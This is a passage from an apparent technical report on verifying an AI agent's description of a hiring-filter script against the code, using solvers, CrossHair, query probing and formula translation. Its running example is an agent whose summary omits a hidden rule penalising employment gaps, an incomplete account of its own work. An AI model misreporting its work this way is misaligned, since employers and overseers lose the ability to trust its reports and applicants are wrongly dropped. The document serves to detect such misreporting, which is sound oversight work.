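The first result covers the most cases. It doesn't settle whether the agent's description was true, but it does simplify the question. If scores are whole numbers, "a score of 70 or more" is correct exactly when m is 70, so somebody only has to look up the value of m. With twenty settings that affect each other, the list of cases is much harder to use, and filling in values from a saved copy is more practical.

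The clock is a parameter that changes by itself. Suppose the script accepts only test results from the last 365 days:

```python
recent = joined[joined.test_date >= pd.Timestamp.now() - pd.Timedelta(days=365)]
```

The condition is test_date ≥ t − 365 days, where t is the time of the run. An applicant can pass in March and fail in April with the same row. Recording t gives an exact condition for that run. If a row function reads the clock instead, each applicant has a separate value of t. If the run then continues past midnight and the function compares only dates, two people who took the test on the same day can get different results.

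Random sampling puts no condition on an applicant's data. The line `joined.sample(500)` picks row positions at random, and only a record of those positions can explain who was selected. With a fixed seed, as in `joined.sample(500, random_state=0)`, the same version of the library picks the same positions from a table of the same length, but adding one applicant can change the selection completely.

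Network calls combine several of these problems. A script might send each applicant's licence number to an online register and keep the applicants whose licence is valid. The analysis could leave the call in the formula as an uninterpreted function, which always gives the same result for the same number, but the register may change between calls. CrossHair can instead skip the call and allow any result. According to Phil, the user can also attach a contract that limits the result, for example to True or False. A proof then covers every result the contract allows, but CrossHair doesn't check that the register obeys the contract. Logging the actual replies avoids relying on the contract, but the result then holds only for the applicants in that run.

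### Trained models as filters

A script can hand the decision to a classifier, a program that has learned from past examples to sort cases into groups:

```python
model = joblib.load("screening.joblib")
columns = ["years", "gap_months", "score"]
p = model.predict_proba(joined[columns])[:, 1]
kept = joined[p >= 0.5]
```

The analysis gets "p(years, gap_months, score) ≥ 0.5" from this code. The condition includes the three columns and the threshold, but everything else is in the model file. With a copy of the file, the analysis can try to write p as a formula. How useful the formula is depends on the kind of model.

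A logistic regression gives each column a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, its condition could be

0.4 × years − 0.1 × gap_months + 0.08 × score ≥ 6

This is short, and a solver can compare it with a description. It also shows that each month of a gap counts against an applicant as much as a score 1.25 points lower.

A decision tree is a series of tests like those in `keep`, so its condition has one part for each route that ends in acceptance. A random forest averages many trees. A forest of 500 trees, each up to ten tests deep, can have 1,024 endpoints per tree and 512,000 in total. The resulting formula is exact but too long for a person to read. A solver may still be able to check a narrow property, such as whether the forest ever accepts someone with less than three years' experience, or it may run out of time.

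Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. In a common type, each unit passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. Each unit therefore acts like an `if`, and a thousand units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of branches.

Agents can also use a language model as a filter:

```python
def keep(r):
    reply = ask_model("Does this CV show leadership? "
                      "Answer yes or no.\n" + r.cv)
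    return "yes" in reply.lower()
```

The analysis can recover part of this condition, because the code specifies the question, the column sent to the model and how the reply is handled. The reply handling has a fault. An applicant passes if the model replies "I can't give a yes or no answer", because that reply contains "yes". If `ask_model` cuts texts after 4,000 characters, the analysis can also show that nothing later in a CV affects the result.

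If the model that turns the CV into a reply runs on the company's own computer, a formula for that step exists in principle, but it could contain billions of numbers. If the model runs on a remote service, the analyst doesn't have the weights needed to build the formula. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, and many services choose words partly at random, so the same CV can get a "yes" and then a "no". An uninterpreted function can't stand in for the call, because it always returns the same output for the same input.

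An analysis can therefore output the condition as "the reply to this question about the CV contains 'yes'", together with a log of the replies. The analyst can check a description such as "the model judged that the CV shows leadership" against the code and the log. However, no program analysis can confirm the description "applicants with leadership experience", because the code does not define leadership. A drawback of the log is that it holds personal data from every CV.

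### Probing a filter by changing its input

When the code is missing or unreadable, someone can still run the script on altered rows and see which ones it keeps. Khurana and Haritsa (2021), in *Shedding Light on Opaque Application Queries*, developed this idea into UNMASQUE, a tool that recovers an SQL query hidden inside an application. It needs permission to run the application repeatedly and a database on which the application returns at least one row. It then works as follows:

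1. Find the tables. UNMASQUE renames each table in turn, and if the application immediately fails, the query uses that table. Applications that filter in ordinary code need a different method.
2. Shrink the data. It splits a table in half and keeps a half that still produces output, until every table has one row. Khurana and Haritsa prove that this always works for supported queries without a `HAVING` clause. Queries with one need a modified procedure.
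3. Find the joins. It changes the sign of key values in one table. If the output disappears, the query matches rows on that key.
4. Find the filters. For each remaining column, it tries the smallest and the largest possible value. If one of them makes the output disappear, it searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving the range.
5. Find the rest. It builds small artificial tables that reveal grouping, totals, sort order and any limit on the number of rows.

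If a row with a score of 90 passes and a row with a score of 0 fails, step 4 needs only about seven runs to find a threshold of 70.

Each search changes one column and leaves the others alone, so it finds the full condition only if the columns don't interact. UNMASQUE accordingly supports filters that join simple tests with "and", where each test compares one column with a fixed value. It also requires any row limit to be at least three, and it allows joins only on keys. The rule on gaps in `keep` falls outside this class because it contains an "or". Applied to `keep` anyway, step 4 gives a different result for each starting row:

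| Starting row | Condition found |
|---|---|
| 6 years, no gap, score 90 | years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70 |
| 6 years, no gap, score 78 | years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months ≤ 12 ∧ score ≥ 70 |
| 6 years, 14-month gap, score 90 | years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 85 |

The first result is the agent's incorrect description. With a score of 90 the applicant passes however long her gap is, so changing the gap has no effect and the method recovers no rule about it. UNMASQUE's final check could reveal the error by running the application and the recovered query on large random databases and on small ones designed to expose subtle differences. Any difference in the outputs shows that the recovered query is wrong, but matching outputs don't prove it correct.

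UNMASQUE correctly recovered all 30 queries within its class that were drawn from three database benchmarks. For the 12 from TPC-H, run on 100 gigabytes of data, each extraction took at most ten minutes and typically a few hundred runs of the application. Khurana and Haritsa also tested it on code that filters records without SQL. It supported 14 of 17 commands in the blogging program Enki and 22 of 33 functions in Wilos, a project-management program that researchers had earlier used to test loop translation. It recovered the correct query for every supported command and function.

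*XPOSE* (Pradhan and Haritsa, 2025) extends the method to queries with "or", comparisons between two columns and nested subqueries. Probing produces a first version of the query, which the language model GPT-4o then corrects using a written description of what the query is meant to do. This combination recovered all 40 of the benchmark queries that needed both parts. XPOSE can take many more runs, over ten thousand for one query with several "or" conditions. Its probing also relies on UNMASQUE's assumption that the database has no missing values, so it isn't designed to discover that `keep` accepts people with no recorded experience.

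Xpose is risky for checking an agent because it relies on a text description. It instructs the language model to check each filter from the probing stage against the text and include the valid ones. If the text were the agent's own account, the model might remove the rule on gaps because the account doesn't mention it. Comparing results on the sample database wouldn't reveal the error if nobody in it had both a long gap and a score from 70 to 84. Xpose also tests the finished query on random databases and on databases designed to expose differences, but these tests aren't guaranteed to catch the error. Someone checking an agent's description should therefore use only the probing stage, or give the model a text that the agent didn't write.

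Classifiers and language models don't fit UNMASQUE's class either. A random forest may accept scores of 72 and 80 but reject 76, so halving the range can find one boundary and miss others. Probing can still show that a particular detail matters. An analyst can submit the same CV with and without a fourteen-month gap, several times each if the replies vary. If the filter consistently rejects only the version with the gap, the gap affects the decision for that CV. The test doesn't show how long a gap must be to matter, or whether gaps matter for other applicants.

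## Turning the agent's description into a formula

A solver can compare the effective predicate only with another formula, so somebody has to translate the agent's sentence into the stated predicate. If the translation is wrong, the solver may report a mismatch that doesn't exist or confirm a false description.

### From the sentence to a condition

The agent wrote: "at least three years' experience and a score of 70 or more; the top 50 are shortlisted". To translate this, the translator first matches the nouns with columns. "Experience" is `years` and "score" is `score`, both as they appear in `applicants.csv`. Next come the comparisons. "At least three" and "70 or more" include the boundary, so they become years ≥ 3 and score ≥ 70, whereas "over 70" would exclude a score of exactly 70. Finally, "and" becomes ∧, because both requirements apply to the same person. (In "applicants with a degree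 and applicants with ten years' experience", the same word joins two groups and would become ∨.) This gives

years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70

For the top 50, we call an applicant eligible if she meets this formula, and we assume that "top" refers to the score. An eligible applicant is certainly on the shortlist if fewer than 50 other eligible applicants score at least as high as she does, and certainly not on it if 50 or more score higher. Otherwise, the result depends on how the script breaks ties, which the description doesn't specify.

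Several other points are open too:

| Open point | Possible readings | An applicant for whom they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing experience | she fails the requirement, or it applies only to people with an entry | no entry for years, score of 75 |
| School | any school counts, or only those in `schools.csv` | school not in the file |
| Ties for place 50 | file order decides, or everyone tied gets in | one of two people with the fiftieth-highest score |
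| Gaps | they play no part, or a rule exists that the agent didn't mention | six years, fourteen-month gap, score of 78 |

Even short instructions can have two reasonable meanings. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result is 1, 2, 3, 4 if one copy of the 2 stays and 1, 3, 4 if neither does. An agent that reports "I removed duplicate applicants" could mean either. In pandas, `drop_duplicates()` keeps the first copy, and `drop_duplicates(keep=False)` keeps none.

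### Whether silence about gaps means that gaps don't matter

Whether the agent's description is false depends on the last row of the table. If we read the description as a partial list of requirements, it means only that everyone who passes has three years' experience and a score of 70, which the rule on gaps doesn't contradict. If we read it as the complete rule, it also means that everyone who meets both requirements passes, and the applicant with the fourteen-month gap is a counterexample.

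Lahiri reports a similar problem. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements that appear in both lists. It didn't require the result to contain every shared element, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an automated check found the omission.

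The complete reading is the better default unless the wording suggests otherwise, as in "among other criteria". On the partial reading, a filter that rejects everybody would match any description. The agent was also describing how it chose the rows, and an employer will use the description to work out who was considered.

Where a point is really open, the translator can write two formulas instead of guessing. If it's unclear what should happen to people with no recorded experience, the pair is:

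```text
must keep:  years present ∧ years ≥ 3 ∧ score present ∧ score ≥ 70
may keep:   (years missing ∨ years ≥ 3) ∧ score present ∧ score ≥ 70
```

A script fits the description if it keeps every row that meets the first formula and no row that fails the second. `keep` accepts people with missing experience, which the two formulas allow. But it drops the applicant with the fourteen-month gap, who meets the first formula, so it doesn't fit the description however we treat missing experience.

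### Who writes the formula

A person, a language model or the agent itself can write the stated predicate.

| Writer | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A person | doesn't depend on the agent | takes time and needs someone who can write logic |
| A language model, with a person confirming | fast, and the person only has to read | the person may approve a wrong formula |
| The agent, along with its code | no translation from prose | the formula may simply repeat the code |

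Writing two comparisons by hand takes a minute, but larger specifications take much longer. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), specifications for 164 small programming tasks took several person-weeks of expert work. Experts also make mistakes. Lahiri reports that in the evaluation that exposed the faulty GPT-4 specification, automated checks found three specifications with wrong labels and two with copy-paste errors, all of which human reviewers had missed.

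If a language model does the translation, tests can catch some errors before a person reviews the result. *SpecProbe* (2025) describes a system that runs each generated specification against test cases. Human experts then review and correct the ones it flags.

If the agent has to supply the formula, it must be specific about points that its prose can leave vague. The employer should then read the formula, or plain sentences that a program has generated from it, instead of the agent's own summary, which could be wrong even if the formula matches the code. The employer will learn about the rule on gaps if the formula includes it, and if the formula omits it, the solver will find a witness, meaning a row that the formula and the code treat differently.

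The CLEVER benchmark tests a much harder version of this arrangement, in which a model must write a specification, a program and the proofs that connect them to a reference. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.621% and argue that one can't tell from such results which part caused a failure. A row filter needs no hand-built proof if a solver can make the comparison, so this figure isn't evidence of how well the arrangement would work for filters.

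### When the translator has seen the code

If a language model is given `keep` when it translates the agent's description, it may copy the rule on gaps from the code into the formula. The solver will then prove that the formula matches `keep` (missing values aside), but this check is circular because it compares the code with itself. The employer will receive confirmation of a description that never mentions gaps.

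*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) contains a possible case of this. Language models that could see the code wrote formal conditions for 110 programs, and 106 of the results were logically equivalent to an expert's. In one of the exceptions, the task description required a non-empty list, but the program handled empty lists safely and the model left the requirement out, possibly because the code didn't need it. In different attempts at another example, Claude Opus 4.5 produced one condition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was correct. The verifier accepted the program with all three, and only separate tests showed which two were wrong.

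To avoid circularity, the translator should receive the description and a list of the columns with their meanings, but not the code or the output. The translator should preferably be a different model from the agent's, since a model may misread its own wording the same way twice.

Even then, the comparisons cannot detect a misunderstanding shared by the code, the description and the formula. If the employer asked for three years' experience in sales and the agent understood three years in any job, all three may contain that error. The description would still match the code, so only someone who knows what the employer asked for could notice the mistake.

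### Astrogator's readable query language

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal language for people who can't read code. Its system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers over a network. One of its formal queries, `create virtual environment with python="3.10" in /user/home/venv`, reads almost like English but has one exact meaning.

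Astrogator keeps technical details out of the query. A user writes `install numpy`, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package's name on each operating system. If the query contained the package name itself, a user could approve a wrong one without noticing. A query language for filters would similarly use "years of experience" instead of `years`, and a fixed table would link each phrase to a column.

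To test Astrogator, Councilman and colleagues had six language models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. They ran the programs on virtual machines wherever possible to find out which were correct, then compared the results with Astrogator's verdicts:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92%) |

Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal queries by hand, so the numbers measure the checker's performance and don't show whether a language model could produce the queries or whether users would understand them.

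Seven of the 70 wrongly accepted programs passed because the query left a case unspecified. One task was to create a file if it didn't exist, and some programs overwrote the file when it did. The query had no "otherwise" part, and Astrogator accepts programs that do more than the query specifies. This makes sense for Ansible, where a program may have to install a tool before using it. In a filter, an extra condition makes somebody lose a place, so allowing additions would let the rule on gaps through.

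Another 61 of the accepted programs would have worked only under extra assumptions, for example that a certain user account already existed. Astrogator lists such assumptions for the user to review, although the evaluation accepted the programs regardless. A filter check could likewise list every column and outside file that affects the selection but doesn't appear in the description. For the applicants script, that list would contain `gap_months` and `schools.csv`.

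### How accurately language models write formulas

Most of the research is on *postconditions*, conditions that a program's output must meet. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) defined the task of generating them from written comments, which it named nl2postcond. The generated postconditions distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code for 64 historical bugs in large Java projects. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) reports that the models failed to produce a correct postcondition for about 39% of the programs in HumanEval, a public set of short Python tasks simpler than the Java projects.

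A formula can accept every correct result and still be too weak, so later studies also test formulas on faulty programs. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) extends the task to conditions on inputs and has ChatGPT write program variants that a good specification should reject. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) uses code from real projects and measures whether a condition exposes defects, partly because a program has no single canonical specification. A formula translated from the agent's sentence likewise needs to be tested on applicants who don't fit the description.

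Prasetya and colleagues' own experiment is close to the problem of translating a description, because they withheld the code. They gave 24 models a written description and a few sample inputs and outputs for each of 40 new tasks, with ten attempts per task. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a reference condition on every test. No model solved every task. Results depended heavily on the form of the condition:

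- More than half of the models generally found a correct answer when the condition needed no explicit loop or recursion, even if it involved statements about all elements of a list.
- Most models failed on conditions that did need a loop or recursion.
- Models did better on conditions for inputs, which were mostly simple, than on conditions for outputs.

The stated predicate for the applicants is a simple condition on an input row, so it is one of the easier kind. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, weak tests can miss errors. The hand-written tests covered every branch of the reference programs, but when Prasetya and colleagues added automatically generated tests, 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers that had passed the hand-written tests failed.

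Yang and colleagues report much lower scores. They asked six models to write specifications for the 164 HumanEval tasks in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if a prover could show that it accepted all the correct examples and couldn't show that it accepted any of about ten incorrect ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with passing specifications for 28% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.2%.

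These numbers are a poor measure of whether the models understood the tasks. 22% of Gemini's specifications and 92% of DeepSeek's weren't valid Rocq. The prover was also a language model and often failed to find a proof. When Yang and colleagues gave it their own experts' specifications, only 30% passed the correct examples, barely more than for Gemini's. The models had also seen a reference program for each task, so the study doesn't test translation from prose alone. For row filters, a small language of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not" would avoid most of the syntax errors, and a parser would catch the rest immediately.

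Scoring by exact text has the opposite weakness of rejecting correct formulas that are written differently from the reference. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview translated requirements for service robots into 72 formal queries. Of these, 69 were syntactically valid, but only 25 (35%) matched the reference text exactly. Many of the others had the same meaning in a different form, such as "B and A" for "A and B". A language model acting as judge accepted 31 more, bringing the total to 56 (78%).

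The true figure is uncertain because the judge was also Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one of the three scenarios, the judge accepted all 25 valid queries that differed from the reference. A solver can directly compare the meanings of two formulas about the same columns, so no such judge is needed for them.

Tagliaferro and colleagues also tested an earlier step, in which the model extracts individual requirements from a longer text. The model missed 28 of the 71 reference requirements. It often left out strict limits and prerequisites, and it added plausible requirements that nobody had stated, such as a safe following distance for a robot. A model translating the agent's description could make both kinds of error, for example by adding "score ≤ 100" because 100 is usually the maximum test score.

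### Comparing two translations of the same sentence

Nobody has a correct formula to check a translation against, or they would simply use it. Gadgil and colleagues get around this with *proof challenges*, which are tests of consistency that a wrong translation is unlikely to pass. In the basic version, a language model translates the same request into SQL twice, once for speed and once for readability, and their system SeQLean tries to prove that the two queries always give the same result. For the agent's sentence, two translations in pandas might be:

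```python
a = joined[(joined.years >= 3) & (joined.score >= 70)]
b = joined[~((joined.years < 3) | (joined.score < 70))]
```

They look equivalent, but `b` keeps an applicant whose experience is missing (NaN) and whose score is 75, while `a` drops her. So either at least one of them is wrong, or the description doesn't settle the case. Either way, a person can be asked whether to keep such an applicant. If SeQLean finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, we don't know whether the translations are equivalent.

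Some translations, such as "score ≥ 70" and "score > 69", are equivalent only if all scores are whole numbers. SeQLean lets the user declare such an assumption and records it as part of the proved statement, so a reader can check whether it's true of the file.

A looser challenge requires one result to contain another. In Gadgil and colleagues' example, every eligible voter must be at least 18, so a query for eligible voters should return only people who also appear in a query for adults. Similarly, every applicant who meets the stated predicate should also satisfy a separate translation of "a score of 70 or more". This would expose a translation that had lost the score requirement.

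Agreement between two translations is evidence that they are correct, because two wrong translations agree only if they are wrong in exactly the same way. This evidence is stronger when the translations are more independent. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both translations are wrong only 1% of the time, and they are wrong in the same way even less often. But if every error comes from one misleading phrase that causes the same mistake in both, they are wrong and agree 10% of the time.

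Different models can interpret an instruction in the same unintended way. Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, meaning both paths to be on the remote computer. All six wrote only programs that copied the file from the computer running Ansible, so comparing the programs with one another would have unanimously supported a reading the researchers hadn't intended. Gadgil and colleagues tested how many pairs of existing queries SeQLean can resolve, but they haven't measured how often matching translations are wrong.

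Two translations of the agent's description would probably both omit gaps, because the description doesn't mention them. Their agreement would support the formula years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70, but it couldn't show whether the agent meant the description to be complete.

### Showing the formula to a reader

Somebody has to confirm the formula in the end, and the employer may not read logic. A program can turn it into sentences with fixed templates:

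```text
An applicant is eligible if both of these are true:
  - The file records at least 3 years of experience.
  - The file records a score of at least 70.
```

These make no difference to eligibility:
  - length of employment gaps
  - school

The 50 eligible applicants with the highest scores go on the shortlist.
The rule for ties is open.
```

The list of things that make no difference is included because a reader who checks only the stated requirements won't think about missing ones. Templates are safer than a language model for this step because a model might hide an error in the formula by writing the sentence the reader expects.

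Examples can reveal misunderstandings that the sentences don't. For each comparison, the solver can supply a row exactly at the limit and one just below it, with all other requirements met. The program then adds a row with a missing value for each column in the formula, and a row with an unusual value for each column outside it:

| Experience | Gap | Score | School in the file | Result under the formula |
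|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | none | 70 | yes | eligible |
| 2.9 years | none | 90 | yes | not eligible |
| 6 years | none | 69.5 | yes | not eligible |
| missing | none | 75 | yes | not eligible |
| 6 years | none | missing | yes | not eligible |
| 6 years | 36 months | 75 | yes | eligible |
| 6 years | none | 90 | no | eligible |

For each row, the reader should decide whether the description leads to the same result before learning what the script does. They should judge by what the description means, even if they would prefer a different rule. The values in the rows must not come from the code. For example, a gap of 36 months is better than one of 13, which would hint at the limit of twelve.

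Such questions helped programmers in a small study that Lahiri describes. The TiCoder system generated several candidate programs for a request, looked for inputs on which their outputs differed, and asked the user whether a particular output was right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user said no, TiCoder eliminated the programs that kept repeats. With TiCoder, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. The study used programming benchmarks, so employers reading about a filter may do better or worse.

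TiCoder also accepts the answer "undefined", and a reader of the table needs that option too. If the employer can't tell from the description whether someone with missing experience is eligible, the row belongs under "may keep", not "must keep". If they answer that a person with a 36-month gap and a score of 75 is eligible, the formula doesn't change, and a script that rejects that person doesn't match the description.

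## Checking whether the two conditions agree

Let E be the effective predicate, which symbolic execution recovered from `keep`, and let D be the stated predicate, which came from the agent's sentence. For rows with no missing values they are:

```text
E = years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70 ∧ (gap_months ≤ 12 ∨ score ≥ 85)
D = years ≥ 3 ∧ score ≥ 70
```

The solver checks two queries. A solution to D ∧ ¬E is a row that the description keeps and the code drops, and a solution to E ∧ ¬D is a row that the code keeps and the description drops. If neither query has a solution, E and D give the same result for every possible row.

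### The two queries for `keep`

A row fails E if at least one of its three parts is false:

```text
¬E = years < 3 ∨ score < 70 ∨ (gap_months > 12 ∧ score < 85)
```

D rules out the first two alternatives, which leaves the third:

```text
D ∧ ¬E = years ≥ 3 ∧ gap_months > 12 ∧ 70 ≤ score < 85
```

One witness row is years = 3, gap_months = 13, score = 70.

For the second query, a row fails D only if years < 3 or score < 70. E excludes both, so the query has no solution. On complete data, everyone the script keeps fits the description.

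In Python, the solver Z3 can do this work without any rearranging by hand:

```python
from z3 import *

years, gap, score = Reals("years gap_months score")
E = And(years >= 3, score >= 70, Or(gap <= 12, score >= 85))
D = And(years >= 3, score >= 70)

solve(D, Not(E))    # prints a witness row
solve(E, Not(D))    # prints "no solution"
```

An analyst can't tell from a single witness which of its values causes the disagreement, but can test a suspected cause by adding its negation to the query. With `gap <= 12` added, the first query has no solution, so everyone the script wrongly drops has a gap of more than twelve months.

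If experience may be missing, the result of the second query changes, and E ∧ ¬D has a witness, for example years missing, gap_months = 0, score = 75. `keep` accepts this person because a comparison with NaN is false, but on the strict reading of the description, she doesn't have three years' experience on record.

With the "must keep" and "may keep" formulas, which leave missing experience open, the queries become

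```text
must keep ∧ ¬E
E ∧ ¬(may keep)
```

The first still has a witness, and the second has none.

### Ten applicants

The solver's answers are about every row that could exist. To find out who is affected in a particular file, the analyst applies D and `keep` to its rows and compares the results. Here are ten invented applicants, with the strict reading of D:

| Applicant | years | gap_months | score | D | `keep` |
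|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 91 | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 88 | drops | drops |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 78 | **keeps** | **drops** |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 66 | drops | drops |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 70 | keeps | keeps |
| 6 | 8 | 24 | 86 | keeps | keeps |
| 7 | missing | 0 | 75 | **drops** | **keeps** |
| 8 | 5 | 12 | 72 | keeps | keeps |
| 9 | 7 | 30 | 64 | drops | drops |
| 10 | 1 | 18 | 80 | drops | drops |

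Both conditions keep five people, but the description includes applicant 3 where the script includes applicant 7. Comparing only the row counts would miss this difference.

If those two hadn't applied, the description and the script would have agreed on everyone in the file, and the solver would still have returned the same witnesses. But in a file of people returning to work after two years away, the rule on gaps would remove everyone who scored at least 70 and less than 85.

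The error's effect also depends on the cutoff. With fifty places, all five people who pass would get one. With two places, both versions would choose applicants 1 and 6, so the error would affect nobody. With three, the last place would go to applicant 3 under the description and to applicant 7 under the script.

### Reading the answers

| D ∧ ¬E | E ∧ ¬D | E compared with D |
|---|---|---|
| no solution | no solution | equal |
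| witness | no solution | narrower: the script drops people whom the description includes |
| no solution | witness | wider: the script keeps people whom the description excludes |
| witness | witness | neither contains the other |
| unknown | any answer | nobody knows whether the script drops people whom the description includes |
| any answer | unknown | nobody knows whether the script keeps people whom the description excludes |

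For `keep`, the result is "narrower" on complete data and "neither contains the other" if experience can be missing. In the second case the two conditions still overlap, because they agree on applicants 1, 5, 6 and 8. A third query, D ∧ E, checks for this overlap. If the agent had reversed the score test and kept people below 70, that query would have no solution, and the script would keep none of the people it should.

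A witness in one direction proves the description wrong even if the check in the other direction returns "unknown", because one row on which the two conditions differ is enough.

The solver correctly reports that D and E are equal when no row can meet either condition. For example, if the file records scores as fractions from 0 to 1 and the analyst gives the solver that fact, no row can meet D or E, and the script returns an empty table. The solver also reports that D and E are equal if the analyst's assumptions about the data contradict each other. The analyst can detect both problems by using the solver to check whether any row satisfies D and the assumptions together, and likewise for E.

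Sometimes the analysis has only a condition N that is too narrow and a condition W that is too wide, with E somewhere between them. Each query then needs the right one of the two:

| Query | If there is no solution | If there is a solution |
|---|---|---|
| D ∧ ¬N | the script keeps everyone the description includes | inconclusive |
| D ∧ ¬W | inconclusive | a real witness |
| W ∧ ¬D | the script keeps nobody the description excludes | inconclusive |
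| N ∧ ¬D | inconclusive | a real witness |

For example, a row that fails W also fails E, while a row that fails only N might still pass.

### Comparing two functions with CrossHair

CrossHair, the tool that runs Python functions on symbols, can look for a witness without a formula for E. Its `diffbehavior` command takes two functions and searches for arguments on which they behave differently. The description has to become a function too:

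```python
# filters.py
def stated(years: float, gap_months: float, score: float) -> bool:
    return years >= 3 and score >= 70

def effective(years: float, gap_months: float, score: float) -> bool:
    if years < 3:
        return False
    if gap_months > 12:
        return score >= 85
    return score >= 70
```

The command is `crosshair diffbehavior filters.stated filters.effective`. If it finds the difference, the output has this form, though the values may vary:

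```text
Given: (years=3.0, gap_months=13.0, score=70.0),
     filters.stated : returns True
  filters.effective : returns False
```

The `float` annotations let CrossHair try missing values too.

The command compares return values, errors, and changes to the arguments. CrossHair's *The Details* gives the example of two seemingly interchangeable functions meant to delete the item at position i from a list. With the list [9, 0] and i = −1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0].

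Several settings control the search:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--max_uninteresting_iterations` | stops after this many attempts in a row without significant progress (5 by default) |
| `--per_condition_timeout` | limits the total processor time |
| `--per_path_timeout` | limits the processor time for one path |
| `--exception_equivalence` | treats two errors as the same always, if their types match, or if their types and messages match |
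| `--unblock` | allows chosen side effects, such as starting another program |

The first setting gives complicated functions more time, because the analysis keeps making progress on them for longer. CrossHair's documentation describes values of 3 to 5 as fast but weak, and suggests hundreds or thousands for a run of several hours.

If CrossHair finds no difference, it prints "No differences found" with the number of attempts (15 in one of the documentation's examples) and a suggestion to run it for longer. The documentation warns that this result "does not guarantee that the functions are equivalent", and that CrossHair probably won't detect differences in complex code.

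CrossHair can also print a stronger message, "All paths exhausted, functions are likely the same!" It printed this wrongly for two functions a user had written to run SQL queries through SQLGlot's Python engine. The functions took a table as a list of dictionaries with fixed field types, and CrossHair stopped too early when it tried to generate such a list. Version 0.0.35 fixed this, according to CrossHair's changelog. Until version 0.0.100, CrossHair could also mark a path as fully explored after the code on it had behaved nondeterministically. Version 0.0.92 fixed the opposite error, in which `diffbehavior` reported that two equal sets were different.

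Even an exhaustive search can miss a change inside a method that both functions call, because CrossHair passes the same object to both. Suppose two versions of a script call `r.adjusted_score()` and differ only inside that method. Both functions then receive a row with the same version of the method, so they return the same result. Comparing the two versions of the method directly would reveal the change.

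### Random rows and boundary rows

Random rows are more likely to miss a boundary error when the file records values more finely. Suppose the code has `score > 70` where the description has "70 or more". Ignoring the rule on gaps, the error affects only applicants with a score of exactly 70 and enough experience. If scores are whole numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 85% of people have enough experience, a test with a hundred random rows misses the error 43% of the time. With scores to one decimal place, that rises to 92%. A solver instead looks for a score that satisfies score ≥ 70 ∧ ¬(score > 70), and finds 70.

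Better-chosen test values close much of this gap. SeQLean, which proves SQL queries equivalent, also has a search that tries small random databases. Gadgil and colleagues used this search to find attacks on login queries, and had it take text constants from the queries because a random string would almost never equal a particular password. The same idea works for thresholds. For `keep`, a tester could use 2, 3 and 4 for years, 11, 12 and 13 for the gap, and 69, 70, 71, 84, 85 and 86 for the score. Combining these values gives 54 rows, and D and E differ on six. Adding a missing value for each column brings the total to 112.

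These rows would also reveal a strict comparison in place of a non-strict one at any of the four thresholds. But they come from constants in the code and the description, so they wouldn't test a threshold read from another file. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the two conditions agree on the remaining rows.

### When the comparison has to cover the whole query

The two solver queries compare tests on a single row, but they are often enough to decide whether the whole script, including its join and cutoff, matches the description. This holds when the description and the script use the same join, cutoff and tie-breaking rule, and differ at most in the row test. If E and D are equal, both versions pass the same rows to the cutoff and produce the same shortlist. If E and D differ, then given a file with one witness row and a `schools.csv` that contains her school, one version shortlists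 her and the other returns an empty table.

However, the agent's description doesn't mention the join, so the two versions differ outside the row test. We then have to check whether the two whole queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result whatever the tables contain. No procedure can do this for every pair of queries.

Query equivalence is undecidable in general because a query can check a record of a computation. Take a program P that needs no input, and a set of tables that is supposed to list the contents of P's memory after each step. A query can test whether the first step is P's starting state, whether each later step follows from the one before, and whether P stops at the last step, returning one row if all three hold and nothing otherwise. If P eventually finishes, some tables contain its complete run, and the query returns a row for them. If P runs forever,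 no finite table can contain a complete run, so the query always returns nothing. The query is therefore equivalent to one that always returns nothing exactly when P runs forever, which no procedure can decide for every program.

### Checkers that prove and checkers that search

Each checker for whole queries has to give something up. One kind tries to prove equivalence for all tables and may fail on queries that are in fact equivalent. The other kind searches for tables that produce different results, but only up to a limit. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, call the first kind sound and the second kind complete. The main examples, largely as Gadgil and colleagues describe them, are:

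| Checker | Aim | Method | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | prove | turns row counts into whole-number arithmetic | loses the meaning of products of two variables |
| QED | prove | brings both queries into a standard form and matches them | treats totals and averages as uninterpreted functions |
| SPES | prove | simplifies both queries with rewrite rules | users have to trust the rules |
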